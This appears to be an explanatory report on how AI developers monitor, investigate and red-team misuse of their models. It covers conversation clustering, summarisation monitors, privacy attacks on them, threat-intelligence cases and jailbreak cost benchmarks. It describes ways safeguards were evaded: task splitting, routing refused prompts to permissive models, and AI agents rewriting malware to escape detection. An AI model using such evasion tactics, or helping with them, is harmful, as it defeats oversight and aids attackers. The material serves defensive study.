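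A badly worded question can make Clio put conversations in misleading categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that such mistakes are hard to catch when privacy protections bar people from reading the originals. Outside researchers who used Clio in 2026 first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

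### Long sessions and split tasks

A model that operates a computer may produce thousands of actions for one user, most of them ambiguous. A click on a button, for example, could be part of testing a website or of running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic handles such cases. Claude briefly summarizes what the user wanted and what happened in each exchange. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that rates the potential harm and cites particular exchanges for a reviewer to check. Unlike Clio, which looks for similarities among many users, this method examines one user's activity in depth.

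The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't specifically covered such attempts. Apart from testers' own attacks, the worst behaviour it had found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Staff compared summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm.

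Even an accurate summary can lead to a wrong verdict. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested language models as monitors of computer-use tasks and found success rates typically between 65% and 85%. Hierarchical summarisation improved the results, especially with a newer model, but the monitors remained too unreliable to be the only safeguard.

Clio and hierarchical summarisation mainly review past activity. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups requests from different accounts as they arrive. It scores each request for suspicion and adds it to the nearest group. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to the same attack. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught cyberattacks split across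 accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, while adding almost no delay to around 99% of requests.

The advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew. The experiments that Brown and colleagues describe in most detail had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If only one conversation in 100,000 on a real service is misuse, it is much harder for the monitor to detect.

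OpenAI has used a similar combination of reading and grouping to look for faults in its own models. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, work out whether ChatGPT was to blame, and group the problems they found. One case was a probable romance scam, in which ChatGPT had polished a user's pleas for a gift card. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch", because the system noticed the distress in the messages that the user wanted rewritten. It would probably have missed a scammer whose messages showed no distress.

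### Privacy objections

Clio's research outputs are supposed to reveal nothing about individuals, but its protections rely on models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested these protections on a local copy of Clio, using public chats and invented medical conversations. The attacker knows a few facts about a patient and plants conversations likely to be grouped with the patient's own, so that the group's description reveals the diagnosis. Among 1,000 chats, an attacker who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom could recover the disease in up to 65% of cases, and was almost always right when the attack produced an answer.

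That was the result for the most vulnerable of four model families. The figure for Claude models was 17%. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it was 26% among 1,000 chats but 2% among 100,000. These tests left out Clio's final privacy check, which the researchers examined separately and found unreliable.

Anthropic replies that the attack is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already send huge numbers of conversations. The distillation campaigns are evidence for the second point. Sampling is still a serious obstacle, because the attacker can't control whether the study includes the victim's conversation.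 If a study uses one conversation in 1,000, an attack on a particular conversation will fail at least 999 times in 1,000.

Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from data it was about to publish. They couldn't, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't test the kind of attacker they describe.

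Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee by mathematically limiting how much any one person's data can change the published result. *Urania* (2025) applies it to chat analysis by releasing only keywords that many conversations share. This protects individuals even from attacks nobody has anticipated, but it would also tend to hide forms of abuse that only a few people practise.

These protections don't work in the same way when Anthropic runs Clio for enforcement, because the aim is then to identify accounts. Users have to rely on Anthropic's limits on who can see the results and how long it keeps them. Tamkin and colleagues recognise that a tool like this could be used to interfere with civil liberties, and say that Clio doesn't support analysis by location.

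Outsiders also have little way to check what companies report. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' usage data: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Anthropic's 2026 pilot partly addressed this. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and were free to publish unwelcome findings. But Anthropic ran the analysis itself and withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards.

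Business customers have more power to object. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported that Anthropic required companies to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic soon said it would soften the rule and let these customers keep the data on their own servers.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes a system called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests. The requests stay on the customer's servers or are encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but can't read the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that nobody outside OpenAI could verify this at the time of the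 announcement, because the company had not yet published the technical details.

If the system works as described, OpenAI will have to decide whether to act on an alert without the context its reviewers normally use to recognise false alarms. A wrongly accused customer can clear its name by sharing the conversations, but a guilty one has a strong reason to refuse. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals among their challenges.

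## Threat intelligence investigations

A reviewer can usually stop once it is clear whether an account broke the rules, but threat intelligence investigators keep going until they know who is behind the account. This often requires evidence from outside the developer's platform.

OpenAI's case study *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts used to debug hacking tools and write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. At least one user had registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

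### From a lead to a ban

That address linked the ChatGPT users' prompts, which OpenAI had, to published reports on the phishing and malware by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity, each of which had its own name for the attackers. An address alone can mislead, since attackers also take over other people's mailboxes, but some of the code the users were developing also resembled malware in those reports. The users wrote in Chinese, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI concluded that the activity was consistent with work for Chinese intelligence but didn't name an agency.

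OpenAI doesn't explain what first drew its attention to these accounts. Its own detection tools or a tip from a partner could have flagged them. A lead can also come from a case that at first seems to need no further action. Anthropic's classifier appeared to have blocked every exchange about the chikungunya grant application, but staff kept looking because the application placed the work at a military research institute. This led them to the platform for virologists.

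Once investigators have one account, they look for others that the same people run. Anthropic used shared infrastructure to find a second group of accounts in a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents. A shared trait is weaker evidence when many unrelated accounts also have it. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which one in 50 connects through a particular commercial VPN (a service that hides a user's location) and one in 100 writes in Simplified Chinese. If the two traits were independent, 200 accounts would have both by chance. The real number would be higher, because people in China need something like a VPN to reach ChatGPT or Claude. A shared private server or registration address is much better evidence.

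Attributing misuse involves several claims, and confidence tends to fall from one to the next. In the case of the dissident monitors, Anthropic had high confidence that the same actor ran both groups of accounts, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients. Anthropic says an attack's sophistication is no longer a useful clue that a state is behind it, because a lone activist with an AI model can now sustain a campaign that recently needed a team. Some attackers also use stolen access keys, which makes their requests appear to come from the keys' owners.

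Users sometimes reveal their operations when they use a model for routine office work. The Chinese operators of a campaign about data centres uploaded a report to ChatGPT that set out their objectives and plans for avoiding detection on social media, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 is an even clearer example, because its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did use it to make fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), which also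 describes their front organisation, which posed as a centre for research on the Indian diaspora.

A classifier would have found little propaganda in those accounts. The reports were more useful to OpenAI's investigators than propaganda would have been, because they described the whole campaign from the inside. But people reporting to their boss have a reason to exaggerate, so investigators have to check each claimed success against what appeared in public.

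Once investigators have mapped as much of an operation as they can, the developer bans the accounts involved, but it can ban only those it has linked to the operation. According to Anthropic, the Chinese technology company Alibaba was copying Claude's reasoning through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A ban can also come too late. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models and kept operating.

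Investigators can learn from abusers who come back. After the virologists' platform returned, Anthropic found that its developers had added an automatic test. The test used prompts that Claude normally rejects, and it failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude had written much of this code because the developers had described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

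The last step is to share the findings. OpenAI gave industry partners the indicators of compromise from its phishing case, which are technical traces, such as a domain or file fingerprint, that let others recognise the same attacker. OpenAI couldn't follow the whole operation itself. The users had also looked into automating their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they went ahead.

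### Evidence from victims' networks

OpenAI and Anthropic normally can't follow an attack once it leaves the chat, except through partners, public reports or whatever the attacker pastes back into the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that AI is only one part of the overall ecosystem. Google has another source because it owns Mandiant, a company that organisations hire to investigate break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of these investigations in 2025. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines Mandiant's cases with evidence from Google's Gemini model and the group's other research.

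The two kinds of evidence reveal different things. Google's analysts watched a group with ties to China ask Gemini for advice on attacking particular software while posing as participants in a hacking competition. They also found malware in Ukraine from APT28, a Russian state-backed group, that prompted a language model to write commands for stealing documents. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* describes both cases and calls the APT28 case the first observation of such malware in live operations. The company that hosted the model would have received requests for one-line Windows commands, which system administrators also ask for, so their purpose was obvious only from the infected computer.

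The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's tracker covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes its most striking case, in which analysts found a server that an attacker had mistakenly left exposed. The server was running a system called exploit_agent, which the attacker had connected to several companies' models and to some local ones. The system compared web applications before and after security updates, worked out what each update had fixed, and wrote and launched attacks on sites that hadn't installed it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole sequence without a human in the loop. Notes in a configuration file were in Russian, and data from victims suggested that the attacker was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

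No single developer could have assembled that picture from its own logs, because each would have had only some of the prompts and none would have had logs from the local models. Google got it because the operator left a server open, a mistake more careful operators avoid. Google also notes that such systems currently give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch, so investigators may be seeing only a minority of operations, the ones that are easiest to detect.

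Other investigators have found similar attacks. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyses break-ins carried out with Cairn, a free framework for running AI agents. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using another such tool, ARTEX, since at least August. The speed of the attacks is also new. CyberInsider reports that, according to Google's analysts, one criminal took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal passwords and other credentials.

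Evidence from victims is also incomplete. Mandiant sees only break-ins that somebody has noticed and paid to investigate, and its staff may be unable to tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attack on a previously unknown software flaw that the company "believe[s]" an attacker developed with AI. Finished code doesn't record who or what wrote it. The developer that hosted the model could settle the question by searching its logs, if it had kept them and knew what to look for.

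### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Investigators at different companies need a shared vocabulary to compare cases, and most use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques. A tactic is a goal, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has a number, such as T1587 for "Develop Capabilities", which includes writing malware.

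Guru and colleagues used the framework to describe the 832 accounts in their study. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques.

Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) sought help developing capabilities to prepare attacks, and nearly all of those worked on malware. About 65% tried to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. The scoring method may explain some of that gap, because the score includes how much the model contributes to the harm a user requests.

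The percentages cover only what attackers used Claude for. An attacker who writes malware with Claude and then moves through the victim's network by hand counts towards the 69% but not the 6.5%. The 832 accounts were a subset of those that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Guru and colleagues chose them because Anthropic knew enough about what the users had done to classify it. A user whom Anthropic caught on the first request would usually have left too little to classify, so the study probably overrepresents people who used Claude for longer or got more out of it.

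The catalogue also has entries for the individual steps of an attack but none for an AI agent that links them together, which is what mattered most about the riskiest account. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people who abuse AI). The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to common security-testing tools and had it carry out large parts of the intrusions, deciding what to do next as it went. GTG-1002 had a risk score of 100 out of 100, but it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add this kind of agent behaviour to the catalogue.

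### Adding risks instead of multiplying them

Security analysts traditionally calculate the risk of an attack by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. If any of these is zero, so is the risk, which makes sense for a forecast because an attack missing something essential will fail. Guru and colleagues add their three parts instead.

The table shows how two invented accounts score on the actor, the model's contribution and the impact. One belongs to a skilled criminal who has built working malware with Claude but has no known victims, and the other to a petty fraudster who has cheated a few people. The product is calculated by dividing each score by its maximum, multiplying the three fractions and scaling the result to 100.

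| Account | Actor (of 35) | Model (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, no known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Petty fraud, a few victims | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6.4 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the fraudster first and would lead investigators to ignore the malware author until somebody got hurt, while adding them reverses the order. The malware author's impact score of zero exaggerates the difference, since Anthropic also gives impact points for potential harm, but the same reasoning applies to low scores.

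Because the scores are added together, someone who meant no harm can get a total close to the malware author's. A beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a program that can spread by itself might get 0 points for the actor, 30 for the model and 20 for impact, for a total of 50. Guru and colleagues defend this on the grounds that Anthropic would want to know about such a case and fix its safeguards. That is reasonable for deciding what to look at first, but a medium score doesn't imply a medium chance of an attack, and a "threat actor" with such a score may pose little danger.

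### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If each half contained about 416 accounts, the difference of 23 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

Better detection is a more serious possibility, and a short calculation shows how much of it would be needed. It is easiest to work with odds, the number of higher-risk accounts for each lower-risk one:

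first half: 0.335 / 0.665 = 0.504

second half: 0.561 / 0.439 = 1.278

ratio: 1.278 / 0.504 ≈ 2.5

The odds that an account Anthropic catches is higher-risk equal the odds among all abusers, multiplied by how many times likelier Anthropic is to catch a higher-risk account than a lower-risk one. If the mix of abusers didn't change, that multiplier must have grown to about 2.5 times its earlier value.

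Better detection alone could produce the reported rise in the share of higher-risk accounts among those caught, even if abusers' behavior didn't change. Suppose there were 1,000 abusers in each half of the year, 335 of them higher-risk. If Anthropic caught 10% of both groups in the first half, it would find 34 higher-risk accounts and 67 others, a higher-risk share of about 33%. If better tools then let it catch 25% of the higher-risk accounts in the second half, but still 10% of the rest, it would find 84 and 67, and the share would rise to 56%.

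Outsiders can't easily judge whether detection improved that much, because Anthropic doesn't publish the share of abusers it catches. One new classifier for a type of request that the old ones didn't cover could produce a factor as large as 2.5. Selection could also produce it, if investigators began to document serious cases more thoroughly and more of those cases therefore had enough detail to enter the study.

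Guru and colleagues note that the users' requests also changed, which they take as evidence of a real shift. In the second half of the year, searches for accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while help with developing capabilities fell by 12%. But these figures come from the same accounts. If Anthropic got better at catching people who work inside networks, the techniques those people use most would also become more common in the data.

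The median number of techniques is a little more helpful. It was 16 in both halves, and it would probably have risen if Anthropic had simply started to write fuller summaries. The score could also have risen because Claude improved during the year, since it includes the model's capacity to enable harm. If the scoring gave newer models more points, identical requests would have earned a higher score in March 2026 than in March 2025. That would be a real increase in risk, but it would not be evidence of a change in users' behavior.

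Some of the rise is probably real, since Google's investigators, who start from different evidence, have seen attackers move from asking for advice to running live operations with AI. The size of the increase is much less certain, but Anthropic could test it by running its current detection tools on stored conversations from both periods. The study also describes the number of such actors as growing, which can't be established from a selected set of 832 accounts.

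### The cases that Anthropic chose to publish

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a few dozen operations in detail. Its seven areas of harm are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the copying of models. In one case, a cell in northern Yemen worked on software for guided rockets. In another, a group in Hunan that included two undergraduates had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. Anthropic picked the report's cases because they were notable, so they are a better guide to what is possible than to what is common.

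The most detailed espionage case is GTG-20006. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, partly because its methods and targets match what others have published about that group. The operators targeted Ukrainian and European government bodies, embassies and makers of military drones. They also broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotel guests, and used that access to direct guests to malware.

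AI did much of the routine work, while a human operator mainly adjusted the instructions. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders have long relied on the effort it takes attackers to replace tools that have been identified. If an attacker can replace a tool automatically, a published file fingerprint may be out of date by the time anyone uses it. Domains and working habits could remain useful for identifying attackers for longer, though this group also had AI register its domains.

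Anthropic could read the planning for this operation, which a victim's investigators rarely can. That makes some of its numbers harder to interpret. The "more than 20" organisations include some that the group had only planned to attack or scanned for weaknesses, but CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described a campaign that "hit" more than 20 organisations.

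The biological cases depend more on judgment. None of the five contains a stated wish to hurt anyone, so Anthropic relied on context, such as false locations, ties to military or state programmes, and a researcher who wanted the identities of toxins kept vague in progress reports. Each of these could have an innocent explanation. Anyone who uses Claude from an unsupported country has to hide their location, and scientists can have commercial or legal reasons for being vague. Anthropic replies that even the scientists may not know what a programme is for. It cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where thousands of people worked on biological weapons and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The example supports Anthropic's attention to institutions, but it also makes suspicion very hard to disprove, because even a scientist's sincere denial could be mistaken.

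Anthropic searched 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harmful uses. This count comes closer to measuring prevalence than anything else in the report, but it covers only the institutions that Anthropic could identify despite their use of resellers and false locations.

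### How far outsiders can check the reports

Developers choose which cases to publish, hold most of the evidence and have an interest in how readers react. In the GTG-1002 case, for example, Guru and colleagues say that the group "successfully compromised" government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They name no victims and give no indicators of compromise, so other investigators have nothing to search for in their own records. The risk score of 100 doesn't support their account independently, since Anthropic based it on its own investigation. The most important claim, that Claude ran large parts of the attack by itself, is the hardest to verify because the conversations are on Anthropic's servers.

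There can be good reasons for silence, since victims may not want publicity and details can help the next attacker. The exploit_agent server and the Cairn break-ins also make Anthropic's account more believable than it was in November 2025, because investigators with no access to Claude's logs have now found AI agents doing similar work. Their findings confirm that such attacks happen, but not that this one happened as Anthropic described it, or that it happened a year earlier.

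The September 2026 report gives outsiders more details they can check. For the dating-app studio, Anthropic published web domains, a network address and the names of ten apps. A security researcher can look up who registered the domains, install the apps and check whether they share a server. A bank could search its records for payments. These checks can establish that the studio exists and that its apps are connected, but not that Claude wrote the messages or that 4,700 of the personas were artificial.

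Outside corroboration has similar limits. Anthropic points to a July 2026 Microsoft report on the hotel Wi-Fi method that GTG-20006 used, which Microsoft calls CaptiveCrunch. That report, published two months before Anthropic's, is strong evidence that somebody was attacking hotel guests this way, but weaker evidence for the attribution to Russia. Anthropic's attribution already relies on public reporting, so the two may agree partly because Anthropic had read what others wrote. News coverage adds even less. CyberScoop's article repeats Anthropic's findings, and a reader who saw both might mistake them for two sources.

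Testimony from people whom an operation has used is more independent. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a think tank with ties to an influence operation. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers say the think tank falsely presented them as affiliates. These researchers have no stake in OpenAI's reputation, and they know first-hand whether they were affiliated with the think tank.

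The objection about self-interest applies most strongly to OpenAI's June 2026 report. It describes two campaigns by accounts that probably originated in China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI needs data centres, and many Americans object to them for their own reasons. Tying the subject to Chinese propaganda could make those people easier to dismiss, even though OpenAI says the operators were exploiting existing concerns and a legitimate debate. Some of the posts linked to accurate news stories about electricity prices.

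OpenAI also reported that a network of fake accounts on X had spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data, so the company was investigating and reporting on a campaign against itself. Its evidence was weaker than for the rest of the report, because none of these accounts appeared to have posted text from its models. OpenAI linked them to the tariff campaign because they repeatedly reposted and replied to that campaign's accounts, and because accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. Most had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them independently. These patterns are fair evidence that the accounts were coordinated, but weaker evidence of who ran them. OpenAI admits that it couldn't establish which institution the tariff campaign's operators belonged to.

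The best reply to the charge of self-interest is OpenAI's own assessment of the impact. OpenAI put the activity in Category 1, the lowest on its scale, meaning that the activity stayed on one platform and didn't spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Most posts got little or no reaction. A company that wanted to frighten readers about its critics could have left this out. Nor does OpenAI give every case a low rating. According to Bot Mutiny, the Russian operation in Latin America was the first that OpenAI had put in Category 5. Still, a low rating doesn't explain why OpenAI devoted a whole report to two campaigns that hardly anyone noticed, and readers can't know which other cases it set aside.

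Anthropic's reports can serve its own interests. It reports no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and credits their safeguards, which also promotes them. Its accounts of Chinese companies copying Claude concern direct competitors. Its admissions of failure deserve more trust because they go against those interests. For example, it reports that Claude complied across many sessions in one Chinese surveillance case without any intervention. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, who then had more success by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking pieces.

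The companies that could corroborate such findings also have a commercial interest in them. Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the attacks they describe, and alarming reports help sales. But they compete with each other and work from different victims' records, so when they independently report the same technical details of an attack, their shared interest is a poor explanation for the match.

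## Red teaming and bug bounties

Red teamers can look for ways to misuse a model before its release, whereas flags, grouped conversations and investigations all start with someone who has already tried to misuse one. Developers also don't have to guess what red teamers were trying to do. A single success proves that a safeguard can fail, and the time and money it took roughly indicate who could repeat it.

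Red teamers can't tell whether, or how often, anyone else is attempting the same attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced exercise that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks. That total depends on how many people took part and for how long, so it doesn't measure how many criminals misuse models.

Much of this work consists of searching for jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new technique for every step of a plan.

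### Who does the testing

| Testers | What they know | Usual access | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | How the safeguards work and where they failed before | Unreleased models, with or without safeguards | Salary |
| Contracted subject experts | Their own field, such as virology | Early versions for a limited time | Fee for time or a finished study |
| Government testers | Security threats, sometimes from secret sources | Early versions, by agreement with the developer | Public salary |
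| Automated attackers | The attacks their designers gave them | As many queries as the budget allows | None, but each query costs money |
| Bounty hunters | Ways of manipulating models | Usually the product that customers use | Prize for success |

Developers use several kinds of testers together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes attacks on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by an internal team, bug bounty participants, the UK AI Security Institute (a British government body) and other outside testers. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

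Testers' access to a model affects what they can learn. If a model gives a useless answer about malware, a tester with only the finished product can't tell whether a safeguard worked or the model lacked the skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that outside evaluators may get a version trained to avoid harm, a version without that training, or both. Testers with both can compare the answers to tell which explanation is right.

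Government testers have had more success than Anthropic's wording might suggest. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes his team's two years of work at the UK institute with most of the leading developers, including attacks that the team found, reported and helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix. He reports that the team broke every frontier model it tested, although better safeguards made this much harder.

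### From threat model to retest

An engagement starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack and what they want. For OpenAI's biology bounties, the threat is someone who finds one prompt that unlocks dangerous biological information and then reuses it. The developer then sets the scope. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one product, the desktop version of its coding tool Codex, so a failure to break it there would be weak evidence that ChatGPT would also resist attack.

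Bug bounties differ in what they count as a successful jailbreak. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, entrants needed one prompt that made the model answer all five safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had required answers to ten. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting each answer, and the chances are independent, it will pass a five-question test on 33% of tries and a ten-question test on 11%. Two developers could therefore both report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, even if one had set a much harder test.

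Once testers find something, the developer has to decide how serious it is, and much can depend on that judgment, as happened with Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

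The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it a borderline case. The company blocks many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and argues that the researchers got no further than that margin. It found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

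Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it. Staff can raise the resulting level but can't lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. For example, a jailbroken model that found the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same output today would get a 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

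Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. Access returned on 1 July. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so a retest has to measure false positives as well as blocked attacks. It should also include variations on the attack, since blocking one wording can leave the underlying weakness in place.

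### The price of a jailbreak

Developers usually test their own models by their own criteria, which makes the results hard to compare. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against flagship models from four companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if it gets a usable answer to at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five risk areas. They then estimate how much it would cost an attacker with their tools to find one.

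Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, each universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None worked against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also tried 500 attacks chosen by one experienced red teamer. Of those, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini, but again none worked against Claude or GPT.

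An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to screen attacks cheaply, confirm the promising ones and stop at the first success (see table).

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
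| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure appears wherever FAR.AI's random search found no universal attack. If 0.3% of the possible attacks were universal, 1,000 random attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. The researchers can therefore be about 95% confident that the true share is lower, so an attacker drawing at random would have to try more than 330 attacks on average. The $14,200 is a minimum price for that search. A longer search without success would have raised it, so it can't be used to rank Claude against GPT. It also doesn't apply to attackers who search differently. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are more expensive but can work better against strong safeguards.

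The prices also depend on the method. An attacker who skipped the cheap screening would pay $954 instead of $206 for Grok in the cyber area. The ranking of the companies stays the same in every variation the researchers tried, but the ranking of risk areas is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a price of $24 for Grok in cyber and calls cyber the model's weakest area, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four areas where Grok failed. The announcement apparently uses the simple average, while the table's method gives less credit for near-duplicates and for attacks that only just pass. The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every area. The technical report defines that attack as one that works in at least one area, and it reports no successful attack on Grok 4.5 in biology.

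The results may overstate safety in biology. When FAR.AI checked its automated graders against 600 responses that people had labelled, the graders had missed a third of the true successes in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten of the expert's attacks passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no passing attacks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyber.

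Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or gave the attacker any uplift. The comparison therefore measures how easily safeguards fail, and someone who spent $102 on Grok might still get wrong answers about chemistry.

Differences between companies matter because attackers can switch models. The virologists' platform switched automatically, so only the weaker company's safeguards would have limited its users.

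### Imitating observed attackers

FAR.AI chose requests that were clearly harmful. Half stated the harm openly, and experts reviewed the other half to remove any that someone could reword into a legitimate question. Using clearly harmful requests makes the answers easier to score, but many of the people developers catch ask for things that look harmless. A model that refused all 360 requests could still help these people, for example by polishing a propagandist's work reports.

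An exercise changes a good deal when testers copy a real case. The Iranian user, for example, got little from Claude with openly malicious requests but did better by splitting up the work. Testers imitating that user would need several days, a new account after each ban and perhaps a second company's model. They would succeed only if they finished with a working operation, since an answer to one forbidden question is of little use. Refusals would be a poor measure of safety, because most of the individual requests would look ordinary. The exercise would also test whether the developer's staff noticed the account, and how soon.

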